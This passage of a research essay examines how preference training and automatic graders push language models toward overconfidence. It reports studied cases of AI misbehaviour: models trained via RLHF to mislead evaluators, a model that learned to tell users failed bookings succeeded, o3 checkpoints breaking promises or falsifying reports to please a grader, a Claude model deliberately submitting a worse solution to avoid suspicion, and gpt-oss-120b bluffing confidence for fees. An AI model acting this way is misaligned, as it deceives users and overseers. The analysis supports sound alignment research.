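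*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. When the employer pays for effort spent on checking, workers in the model hand over less work unchecked, and AI use lowers quality for a smaller range of workers. The effect depends on the worker's abilities and on the employer being able to observe the checking.

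Showing users more of the AI's working is not a reliable substitute. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw each step of a language model's decision process became more critical but also more overloaded, and the teams performed no better.

### When honest uncertainty wins

The blog post on verification compares AI with satellite navigation, which most people trust without checking. A wrong turn is easy to see, plainly the device's fault and apparent within minutes. Users' reactions will favour an adviser that is honest about its doubts only if errors are similarly visible, traceable to the adviser and discovered before users next choose whom to ask. The table applies these conditions to some common uses of AI. Its entries are rough judgments, and a careful user could change several of them.

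| Use | Does an error become visible? | Can the user trace it to the AI? | Before the next choice? | What users' reactions probably favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that must pass a good set of tests | Usually | Usually | Yes | Honest uncertainty |
| A reference for a legal brief | If someone looks it up | Yes | Only if they look before filing | Honesty with careful users, bluffing with others |
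| A sales forecast for next year | Yes | Partly, since luck also matters | No | Confidence |
| Advice on a mild symptom | Rarely, since most people recover anyway | Rarely | Rarely | Confidence |
| A fact to settle a casual argument | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Confidence |

An adviser can get away with a bluff if just one of the conditions for holding it accountable is missing. Everyone can see when a sales forecast proves badly wrong, but by then the company has used the adviser for a year, may have moved to a newer version and can blame the economy. A false reference is easy to trace and quick to check, but it does the adviser no harm if nobody looks it up.

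The same user can therefore penalize a chatbot's unwarranted confidence on one subject and reward it on another. A programmer who sees the chatbot's code fail learns within minutes to discount its confidence about code. If they then ask it about a rash, they have no similar experience to draw on, and a confident answer will probably seem better than an uncertain one.

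## What training on ratings and correct answers does to stated confidence

When a user believes a confident answer about a rash, that affects one conversation. If the user also rates the answer highly and the developer trains on that rating, it changes how the model answers everyone else. Training with automatic graders that mark final answers right or wrong also affects the answers every user gets. Both kinds of training can leave a model overconfident, but in different ways.

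### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Preference training usually has three steps:

1. The model writes two responses to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a second network that scores responses, so that its scores predict the raters' choices.
3. The developer adjusts the original model, called the policy, to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

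A rater's taste for confident answers enters at the first step, and the second turns it into a number. The usual formula is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

In the first section's example, raters preferred the confident answer to the hedged one 60 per cent of the time, so the formula scores the confident answer 0.41 higher. If the third step runs to its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the confident version by e^(score gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. A model that starts out confident on 10 per cent of hard questions ends up confident on 87 per cent of them with β at 0.1, but only 20 per cent with β at 0.5.

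The raters' preference can be much weaker than that. If they favour the confident version by 53 to 47, a difference they may not even notice, a β of 0.1 still raises the model's share of confident answers from 10 to 27 per cent.

Truth affects a model's ratings only if raters recognise it. *The Polite Liar* concludes that preference training makes models indifferent to truth, which is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by "bullshit". I think that goes too far, because raters catch some errors and developers can hire raters who catch more. But on questions raters can't check, the description seems about right.

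### What reward models score highly

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a public reward model on the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. Taken at face value, those scores imply that raters would prefer an expression of certainty to a hedge 94 per cent of the time.

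The human choices used to train the reward model showed much weaker preferences than the model itself. In the datasets its developers used, hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones, so a text with a hedge won about 47 per cent of the time. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Raters therefore did not especially like "I'm certain", but they mildly disliked expressions of doubt, which favours plain assertion.

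The scores and the choices may differ partly because of the test itself, since it is odd to score an opening with no answer after it. The human data are weak for a different reason: raters compared whole texts, and the hedged ones may have been worse in other ways.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) removes that second problem by keeping the response the same and changing only the confidence score attached to it. Two reward models consistently gave more reward to the version with higher stated confidence, whether the response was good or bad, although both could distinguish good responses from bad ones without the confidence scores. A reward model that rewarded calibration would have favoured low confidence on the bad responses. The test isolates a bias in the reward, but it doesn't measure how much of a trained model's overconfidence comes from that bias.

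### Before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and a version trained on example responses used more hedges than expressions of certainty when asked to say how sure they were. The version with preference training used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal, but Meta had added both kinds of training at once, so that comparison can't separate their effects. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

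The best-known measurement from that period is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before post-training (everything done after the model has learned from its huge body of text), the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but the match was much worse afterwards.

That result is about the probability of producing each answer, not the confidence the model states. Training can distort that probability even if it doesn't reward confident wording. Suppose a model's information makes answer A 60 per cent likely to be right and answer B 40 per cent. If it picks between them in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 60 per cent of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the probability of producing A towards 100 per cent, and the model looks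 overconfident although it has learned nothing new.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and co-authors at Anthropic found that a preference-trained model looked badly calibrated, but that a single adjustment to spread out its probabilities largely corrected the calibration. Training had evidently preserved most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

The same arithmetic weakens the repetition test that exposed DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays. A model trained to commit to its best guess might answer 3 July every time without having any better evidence for that date.

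### Approval without correctness

Preference training can also teach a model to make a better case for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models on two tasks. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the most common form of preference training.)

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 people hired online, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after the training.

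The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and the other on people's judgments of arguments in this kind of task. In the programming task, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the official set. Wen and colleagues chose that rule to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

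| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training (%) | Change in approval of wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8, then 48.2 | +23.5 |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9, then 58.5 | +24.1 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3, then 45.7 | +18.3 |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the second row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The people whose judgments trained that reward model had no time limit, so rushed training ratings can't explain the result. The evaluators had three minutes, however, which may have made them easier to mislead.

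The evaluators' comments suggest how the models did it. The reading models selected or invented favourable evidence and kept even false arguments consistent. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

This is the strongest evidence that optimising for approval can make an adviser more convincing without making it more accurate. It is weaker evidence about stated confidence, because the experiment did not separate the effect of confidence from the effects of invented evidence or muddled code. We also can't tell from the approval figures whether the models had any internal sign that their answers were wrong. It might also have been easier for larger models to raise their scores by getting more answers right.

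Feedback from users can reward false claims of success too. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and co-authors trained models on the reactions of simulated users. In one task, the model had to make bookings through a system that sometimes failed, and it learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. The users rated the conversation before they could have discovered the failure, so the lie earned a good rating. Real users might be more suspicious, but many of them also rate an answer before they know how it turned out.

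### When only the final answer counts

Much of reasoning models' training uses a simpler reward. On a maths problem or a coding task, an automatic grader gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Because no person rates the answer, raters' preference for confidence can't affect the reward.

This reward discourages abstention for the reason given in the section on grading rules, but it gives the model no reason to lower its stated confidence and no direct reason to raise it. If an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.3 whether the model says it is certain or 30 per cent sure.

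In practice, such models tend to be overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, on maths problems with several different rewards. The model ended up overconfident when it was rewarded only for correctness, but well calibrated when the reward also scored its stated confidence. The starting model and the problems were the same, so the reward must have made the difference. Other models and datasets showed much the same pattern, with one exception that the researchers attributed to badly formatted answers.

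A reward that ignores confidence can still change it indirectly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form gives

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward.

The researchers first tried this on a toy policy, where reward depended only on the quality of an action and a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

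Confident wording could spread in the same way. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem sound confident and are right 60 per cent of the time, while the other half sound unsure and are right 40 per cent of the time. If each round of training copies attempts in proportion to their reward, 60 per cent of attempts sound confident after one round and 98 per cent after ten. A confident tone is useful evidence at the start that an answer is right, but by the end the model uses it for nearly all its answers, about 40 per cent of which are wrong.

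The effect would reverse if the unsure attempts were right more often, perhaps because they came with more careful working. It also depends on the model producing both kinds of attempt. In the toy experiment, a trait that no action displayed could neither grow nor shrink. When Zhou and colleagues collected answers without asking for confidence or reasoning, only about 5 per cent contained any wording about certainty. If a model almost never hedges, there is very little hedging for training to reward, even if the developer wants more.

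### Learning what the grader wants

Learned habits are enough to explain the model's behavior described so far. The model may instead learn to work out what its evaluator wants and provide it, which would be much closer to the career concerns of Holmström's manager.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In a famous example of reward-hacking, an AI-controlled boat in a racing game collected points by going round in circles. The AI had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't seeking reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example by deciding not to cheat on a coding test because the grader might notice.

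You can't usually tell a reward-seeker from a well-meaning model by its behavior, because both do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, addressed this by changing what models believed about their grader. They used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

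They then trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One set described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and a second set swapped the preferences. The styles differed only in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If a copy changed its style to match the grader's supposed preference, its belief about the grader was affecting what it did.

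Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding evaluations. The results changed much less between checkpoints when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents.

Another test is closer to a situation where a model could admit ignorance. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then must either break the promise or admit that it failed the task. The documents described a grader that rewarded either honesty or finishing the task, and an OpenAI leadership that wanted whichever one the grader didn't reward.

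| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after seeing documents that favoured finishing the task. Its usual behaviour was therefore what you would expect from a model that assumed the grader wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

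Højmark and colleagues also review signs of reward-seeking in other models. According to their summary of Anthropic's reports, a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the right answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is the kind of concern for appearances that the theory describes, but here it led the model to hide how much it knew.

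None of these tests measured confidence in factual answers. They used mostly short coding tasks and a single o3 run, and the checkpoints were not the released o3. But if the result carries over to factual answers, a reward-seeking adviser might admit doubt when it thinks the grader rewards candour, and might bluff when it thinks nobody can check.

### How general is reward-seeking?

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get their own invented documents right, had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work well on it. The Olmo result is still a good reason not to assume that every model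 trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

An older theoretical objection comes from *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that trained agents won't generally come to value reward itself. A model rewarded for correct sums may just get better at sums. The o3 results don't refute this, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the grader's approval only as a means to something else. But the results do make it harder to argue that the grader plays no part in a trained model's decisions.

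Which of these happens probably depends on the details of the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and verifies it in experiments on several training pipelines and models. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it starts out rare.

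Suppose a model gets 1,000 training attempts. If they are all on one task, training can reinforce a trick for that task up to 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, training can reinforce a trick for any one task only 10 times, but it can reinforce "work out what the grader checks" on all 1,000 attempts.

"Do what the developer intended" is just as general, though, and training reinforces it just as often if the grader always rewards it. So training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour pleasing the grader over honesty. Flawed grading does, because on the tasks the grader gets wrong, only a model that seeks reward scores well. A grader that accepts confident guesses is wrong in this way on every question the model can't answer.

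### Missing incentive or missing knowledge?

All these explanations assume that a model could report its uncertainty if training rewarded it for doing so, but perhaps it can't. A model that can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones will sound equally sure of all of them, whatever its rewards.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1's hedges fell on wrong moves hardly more often than random hedges would have, and a carefully written prompt didn't eliminate the failures in AbstentionBench. Hedges from Zhou and colleagues' models were a somewhat better guide to errors, but still not a very good one. On questions with four options, the models were right 53 per cent of the time when they expressed certainty and 32 per cent when they hedged.

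A model's inability to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones explains misplaced hedges better than it explains a shortage of hedges. Such a model could still be well calibrated by reporting that it is right about half the time on similar questions. A model that expresses certainty and is wrong 47 per cent of the time must also have a wrong estimate of its average accuracy or no incentive to report it. Training that rewards only correctness gives it no incentive to learn that average.

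The Qwen experiment shows that at least some models can learn to do better, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations. A reward for calibrated confidence may get a model to report uncertainty it could already detect, or it may teach the model to judge its own answers for the first time. The committee experiment in Rotterdam separated the explanations more cleanly because the members' evidence stayed equally good while their incentives changed, whereas training can change both a language model's ability to judge its answers and the confidence it states.

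Researchers could separate them by estimating a model's confidence from its internal activity before and after training. If, after training, that estimate still distinguished right answers from wrong ones but the model's wording no longer did, the training would have suppressed information the model could have reported.

Wen and colleagues tried something similar with a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at spotting flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it did no better than chance on the wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' own models. Those models may have had no internal sign that the answers were wrong, in which case the raters had rewarded persuasive mistakes. But the probe was built to detect planted flaws, so it may also have been detecting the wrong signal.

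## Testing an AI agent that users can hire again

If a model is told its chance of success before it reports its confidence, missing knowledge of that chance can't explain its overconfidence. Arghal and colleagues gave a model this information in their Confidence Game, which formalises the case of the engineer who repeatedly decides whether to trust a coding agent. They first worked out what a purely self-interested agent would report, then put a language model in that agent's place.

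### The rules of the game

The game has two rounds, with one task in each. A completed task is worth 1 to the user, who can either do it personally, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.10. The user therefore does better to delegate whenever the agent's chance of success is above 60 per cent. The agent completes 85 per cent of easy tasks and 15 per cent of hard ones.

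Only the agent knows whether a task is easy, and it reports either high or low confidence. As in the engineer's case, the user pays the fee and sees how the agent performs only if they delegate the task. They pay even if the agent fails.

The user does not know how able the agent is or whether it is honest. Able agents find 80 per cent of tasks easy, and less able ones only 20 per cent. Honest agents always report truthfully, while strategic ones report whatever will earn them the most over both rounds.

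### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose the user gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of being honest and a 50 per cent chance of being able, and expects even strategic agents to tell the truth. The user then takes a high report to mean that the task is easy, and delegates it. If the agent fails, the user attributes the failure to bad luck, since 15 per cent of easy tasks fail anyway. Whatever the task's outcome, the high report also raises the user's estimate of the chance that the agent is able from 50 to 80 per cent, while a low report would reduce it to 20 per cent.

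A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, take the fee, fail and still get the next job. If it told the truth, it would lose both fees, because the user would then think it only 20 per cent likely to be able and would no longer trust its high reports. So every strategic agent would bluff, and the user's trust would be misplaced. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. Their proof excludes final-round equilibria that both sides would prefer to leave. If those are allowed, honest reporting can be an equilibrium in unusual cases, but only where the agent earns the same whatever it reports.

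In the last round strategic agents have no future to protect, so they always claim high confidence. The user will still delegate if enough of the high reports are genuine. At the paper's parameters this requires

chance of an easy task / (chance of a strategic agent × chance of a hard task) ≥ 1.8.

If every probability is 0.5, the left side is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2. The user delegates, knowing that a third of high reports are bluffs.

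### What one failure costs

A bluff in the first round is riskier, because a failure may cost the agent the second job. Arghal and colleagues sort reputations by what the user would do if every strategic agent bluffed:

- With a robust reputation, the agent keeps the user's trust even after a failure.
- With a fragile reputation, it keeps that trust after a success but loses it after a failure.
- With an exposed reputation, it loses that trust after any delegated high report, even if it succeeds.

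If half of all agents are able, a reputation is robust when the user puts the chance of honesty above 88 per cent and fragile when the user puts it between 44 and 88 per cent. Below 44 per cent, the user won't delegate to an agent that might always be bluffing. Exposed reputations are rare at these parameters.

A strategic agent with a robust reputation always bluffs, so the agents whose honesty users doubt least are free to bluff the most. With a fragile reputation, it always bluffs only if it is impatient enough:

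weight on this fee / weight on the next fee > chance that a bluff fails.

The myopia threshold is the share of its total weight that an agent must put on the current fee for bluffing to be worthwhile. A bluff on a hard task fails 85 per cent of the time, so the threshold there is about 46 per cent. An agent with an exposed reputation must put more than half its weight on the current fee, because it is certain to lose the next job if it bluffs.

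The 50-50 case is fragile. If all strategic agents bluff, a failure lowers the user's estimate of the chance that the agent is honest from 50 to 13 per cent, and the user won't delegate again. An admission would convince the user that the agent is honest and guarantee the next job if the agent then reports high confidence. An agent that puts 65 per cent of its weight on the current fee bluffs, because a bluff is worth 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.15 ≈ 0.70 fees and an admission 0.35. If it puts 25 per cent on the current fee, a bluff is worth about 0.36 fees and an admission 0.75, so it does better to admit.

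The patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks, 65 per cent of them according to the paper's formulas. It doesn't become fully honest, because a user who expected honesty would forgive its failures. Since strategic agents now make some of the admissions, an admission raises the chance that the agent is honest only to 74 per cent, and the chance that it is able falls to 20 per cent. The user is then indifferent between accepting and rejecting the agent's next high report. If the user accepts it 48 per cent of the time, bluffing and admitting are both worth 0.36 fees, so the agent has no reason to change.

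Making this agent more patient doesn't reduce its bluffing as long as its patience stays below the threshold. It still bluffs on 65 per cent of hard tasks, and only the user's willingness to delegate after an admission changes. With other starting beliefs, the user is undecided after a failure instead, but the bluffing rate still doesn't depend on patience.

### Why an agent might hide its confidence

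An agent that expects to fail can protect its record by getting the user to turn it down, but a low report normally loses the fee. Strategic agents in this game therefore understate their confidence only in the strange case where the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one.

Because honest agents report every easy task as easy, strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the share of hard tasks they report as easy exceeds the share of easy tasks they report as easy by at least h / (1 − h), where h is the chance that an agent is honest. If 30 per cent of agents are honest, the gap must be at least 43 percentage points. If h is above one half, no gap is large enough. This limit does not depend on the fee or the value of the task. Even when the gap is large enough, strategic agents that report easy tasks as hard must also report some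 hard tasks as easy, so underclaiming never appears on its own.

### What the language model did

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they explained the game and told the model that it was strategic and able. They also told it its true chance of success on the task, which was 85 per cent in some prompts and 15 per cent in others, and the user's current beliefs about its honesty and ability. They combined five values for the chance of honesty with five for the chance of ability, and tested each of the 25 resulting belief states with four weights on the current fee. They collected 3,999 valid reports.

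The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the hard tasks, which it knew it would probably fail. It also reported high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks, so nearly all its errors overstated its confidence. The table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks.

| Reputation | Current fee has 5% of the weight | 25% | 45% | 65% | Equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (7 belief states) | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% | Always 100% |
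| Fragile (9) | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% | 57% on average, then 100% at the highest weight |
| Too weak for delegation (9) | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% | None |

The model bluffed more once the current fee mattered enough, as the theory predicts for fragile reputations. But its bluffing made the same jump with robust reputations, where a failure carried no penalty. It also did not always bluff in the cases where the theory predicts constant bluffing.

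Scruples may be one reason the model did not bluff more, but its own estimates suggest another. Before each report, the prompt asked the model to state what it expected to earn in each round from each possible report. When the totals differed, it chose the report with the larger total 95 per cent of the time. But its estimates were too pessimistic. In states where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put its chance of getting the job at 68 per cent on average. When its reputation was robust, the fee for the next job was guaranteed, but the model valued that job at 44 per cent of the fee. A model that understood its user better might therefore bluff more.

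### Real questions

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once when simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, and once inside the game. The researchers collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| Measure | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
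| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between the two | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was 0.90 or higher | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap doubled, but this is weaker evidence of feigning than it looks, because less than half of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from worse answers, and the researchers couldn't establish why the game made them worse.

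The fourth row is more worrying for a user. Outside the game, the model's confidence was a useful sign of which answers were right, but inside the game it was only half as useful. More than half of the confidence levels reported in the game were exactly 1.

### Why knowing about the bluffs doesn't help much

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much of the benefit of having a perfectly honest agent, rather than no agent, would be lost at the 56 per cent bluffing rate. A naive user, who takes every report at face value, loses 68 per cent of the benefit. A sophisticated user, who knows exactly how often strategic agents bluff, still loses 71 per cent as much as the naive user.

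The 50-50 case shows why. An honest agent would raise the user's average payoff per task from 0.50 to 0.625. If strategic agents instead bluff on 56 per cent of hard tasks, 14 per cent of all tasks are bluffs. The user earns an average of 0.05 by delegating one of these tasks, compared with 0.50 by doing it themselves. The naive user therefore loses half of the possible benefit in this round. The sophisticated user knows that some reports are bluffs but can't tell which. They work out that a high report now means a 70 per cent chance of success, which is still above 60 per cent, so they also delegate and lose the same amount.

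Knowledge helps mainly when bluffing is so common that the user should refuse the agent. If every agent is strategic, a naive user is better off without one unless at least 64 per cent of agents are able. A larger share of able agents reduces the damage, but even when all are able, the naive user loses 36 per cent of the benefit.

The 68 per cent figure rests partly on an assumption. The experiment recorded only first-round reports, and the calculation assumes that every strategic agent bluffs in the second round, as the theory predicts. About two thirds of the naive user's loss occurs in that round.

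### A test for feigned confidence

The two experiments suggest a procedure for testing other agents:

1. Find out what the model knows, either by supplying its chance of success or by measuring its confidence in a neutral setting.
2. Record its answers and confidence when nothing depends on them.
3. Ask again with an incentive, such as a fee that it earns only if the user relies on it.
4. Compare the reports, the accuracy of the answers and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

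If a model is equally overconfident with and without the incentive, it may not recognize its limits, or training may have led it to overclaim routinely. If its confidence in the same answers rises only when confidence earns money, it is feigning knowledge. Each step can still give a misleading result.

Giving the model the odds rules out ignorance as an explanation, but it also turns the task into a number puzzle, where a model may bluff more readily than it would about a customer's software. Measuring the model's confidence is more realistic, but the starting point is less certain. On the mathematics questions, the model was already overconfident by nearly 10 percentage points before the game began. A model that had learned to bluff everyone all the time would show no change and so pass the test.

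A baseline must differ from the game only in the incentive, and this is hard to arrange. In the game, the model often wrote out the value of its answer instead of the option's letter, and a grader that looked only for letters would have marked those answers wrong. Even after the researchers corrected for this, accuracy fell by 6 points. A simple remedy would be to fix the answer in advance and ask, with and without the incentive, how likely it is to be right. Accuracy then can't change, so any difference must be in the reported confidence.

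Role-play is the most serious problem with the third step. The prompt told gpt-oss-120b to maximise its payoff, called it strategic in capital letters and explained that a strategic agent's report need not be true. A model that follows instructions well might bluff just because the role calls for it. Putting more weight on the current fee did raise the bluffing rate from 50 to 65 per cent across all belief states, so the model was responding to the payoffs to some extent. A better control would keep the game's wording but pay the agent the same fee whether or not the user delegates, so that any remaining bluffs would come from the role.

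Small changes in the prompt's wording can also change the result. Arghal and colleagues tried five usable versions, and the bluffing rate ranged from 56 per cent, their headline figure, to 86 per cent. In a sixth version, which didn't explain what the user wanted, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must say the opposite of the truth, so it understated its confidence on easy tasks. The researchers discarded that version, but a tester who had used it alone might have concluded that the model tends to understate its confidence.

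The comparison at the end depends on whose reactions the tester has in mind. The user in these experiments was a formula that applies Bayes' rule perfectly, not a person. Real people take longer than the formula to notice some bluffs, and resentment makes them react faster to others. The model also never played a second round, so it never lost a customer. The results show how one model reports when it reads about future consequences, but not how an agent would behave after months of being rehired or dropped by real people.

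### Advisers that add their bias to the answer

*Truthful AI Advisors* runs a similar test on eight models but gives the adviser a different motive. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a listener, who tries to guess the number. The adviser wants the guess to be slightly too high, by up to 0.12. As the first section explained, theory predicts that such an adviser will reveal only which broad interval contains the number, and that there will be fewer intervals when the conflict of interest is larger.

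The models didn't do this. By default, they generally reported the true number plus their bias. If the number was 0.40 and the adviser's goal was a guess 0.12 too high, it reported 0.52. A listener who has learned the pattern can subtract 0.12 to recover the true number. Among the first four models tested, telling the adviser to be honest or to maximise its own payoff made almost no difference.

The researchers then told each model how many intervals the theory allows, to see whether it could work out where they lie. As a check, they also gave it an impossible number of intervals. A model that actually does the calculation should notice the problem and may give the correct intervals instead. The ranges cover four sizes of bias.

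| Model | Messages stating a correct interval, given the right number (%) | Messages stating a correct interval, given an impossible number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99 | 9–35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80 | 0–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64 | 0–1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45 | 0–1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

Only the first four are reasoning models. Some models can produce the strategic answer with a hint, although only Gemini 3.5 Flash gave much sign of checking whether the hint made sense. The formula is also well known, so the models may have reproduced it from their training text.

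None of them used this ability unprompted, but that is weak evidence of honesty, because vagueness gave the adviser no advantage. The simulated listener learned from the messages how to interpret them, so it could decode exact numbers. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser loses 0.0144 (the square of the bias) by revealing the number and 0.0496 by using the theory's two intervals. The intervals are the adviser's best choice only against a listener who expects them.

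Calling these advisers truthful is also generous. A listener who takes numbers at face value will respond to "0.52" with exactly the guess the adviser wants, so the message misleads that listener even though it is harmless to another.

Both studies found that models shift their reports in the direction that is rewarded, and that they convey more information than the self-interested adviser in the theory would. The studies differ on how much damage the shift does. A listener can learn to correct for a constant shift, but in the Confidence Game a bluff uses the same words as an honest high report, so no correction can separate the two. This is partly because the game allows only two reports. But the model's confidence also became less informative on the mathematics questions, which allowed any number from 0 to 1.

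The benchmark also had a measurement problem similar to the one with the mathematics answers. Its original software for interpreting messages misread those that stated intervals, which led to a convincing but false classification of the models. The researchers found the mistake only when they scored the text of the messages directly.

### When being hired again encourages honesty

Repeated work gives an agent a reason to be honest if users can learn from its record and the agent values future jobs. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a listener who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may give accurate information for a while so that the listener believes it later, when more is at stake. If one lie will expose an agent, and it could gain 1 by lying today or 10 by lying next month, it does better to wait. The listener benefits from the honest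 period, but a good record on small tasks is poor evidence that the agent will be honest on a large one.

In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Drew Fudenberg, Ying Gao and Harry Pei (2022) study a patient player who meets a series of partners, each only once, and tells each one what it will do before acting. An honest player always does what it announced. The patient player can secure a high payoff from a reputation for honesty if its partners are unsure which actions are available to it at the time. If they know, it may do badly. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to the announcement is a promise such as "I will run the tests before I submit the code", which the user can check against what the agent did.

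A statement of confidence is much harder to check, because an agent that honestly reports 85 per cent confidence can still fail a task. Suppose a user knows that an agent is able but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that it is honest. The agent reports high confidence on 20 tasks, completes 14 and fails 6, which is about average for an able agent that always bluffs. The results alone lower the chance that it is honest from 50 to 19 per cent, so the user still has real doubt.

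The missing admissions are stronger evidence. An able, honest agent meets a hard task one time in five, so it would report high confidence on 20 tasks in a row only about once in 87 such runs. Users should therefore track how often an agent admits that a task is beyond it, as well as how often it fails. This works best against an agent that always bluffs. An agent that bluffs on only two-thirds of its hard tasks would be much harder to catch.

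### Agents that can change their name

A long record gives an agent no reason to behave well if the agent can abandon it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines markets where software agents sell services under names that nobody has tied to a person or company. Some blockchain systems already give agents a public identity and a record of customer ratings, but anyone can create another identity cheaply.

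In the model, reputation consists of the average rating and the amount of evidence behind it. A higher rating and more evidence each bring in more business. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee, or it can take part of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

Suppose an agent handles 100 euros of business per period and can either earn a 5 per cent fee or steal 40 per cent. Stealing immediately brings in 35 euros more than honest work, but the agent then loses 5 euros for every period it needs to rebuild its business. If we ignore discounting and other costs, theft pays whenever rebuilding takes fewer than seven periods. If the market makes the agent deposit 30 euros and confiscates the deposit after a theft, the immediate advantage falls to 5 euros, and a single period without work cancels it out.

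A better reputation can make theft more tempting, because customers entrust more money to the agent. If starting again costs a fixed 50 euros, the agent in the example has no reason to steal. With ten times as much business, stealing would leave it 350 euros ahead. Gatta and colleagues show that the temptation grows with reputation when the amount an agent could steal rises faster than the value of its future honest work.

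They also find that a forced restart can deter an agent better than a bad review under its old name. A bad review leaves much of a long track record intact, while a restarted agent has to rebuild its record from almost nothing. Discipline weakens when an agent loses little by restarting and users soon trust newcomers.

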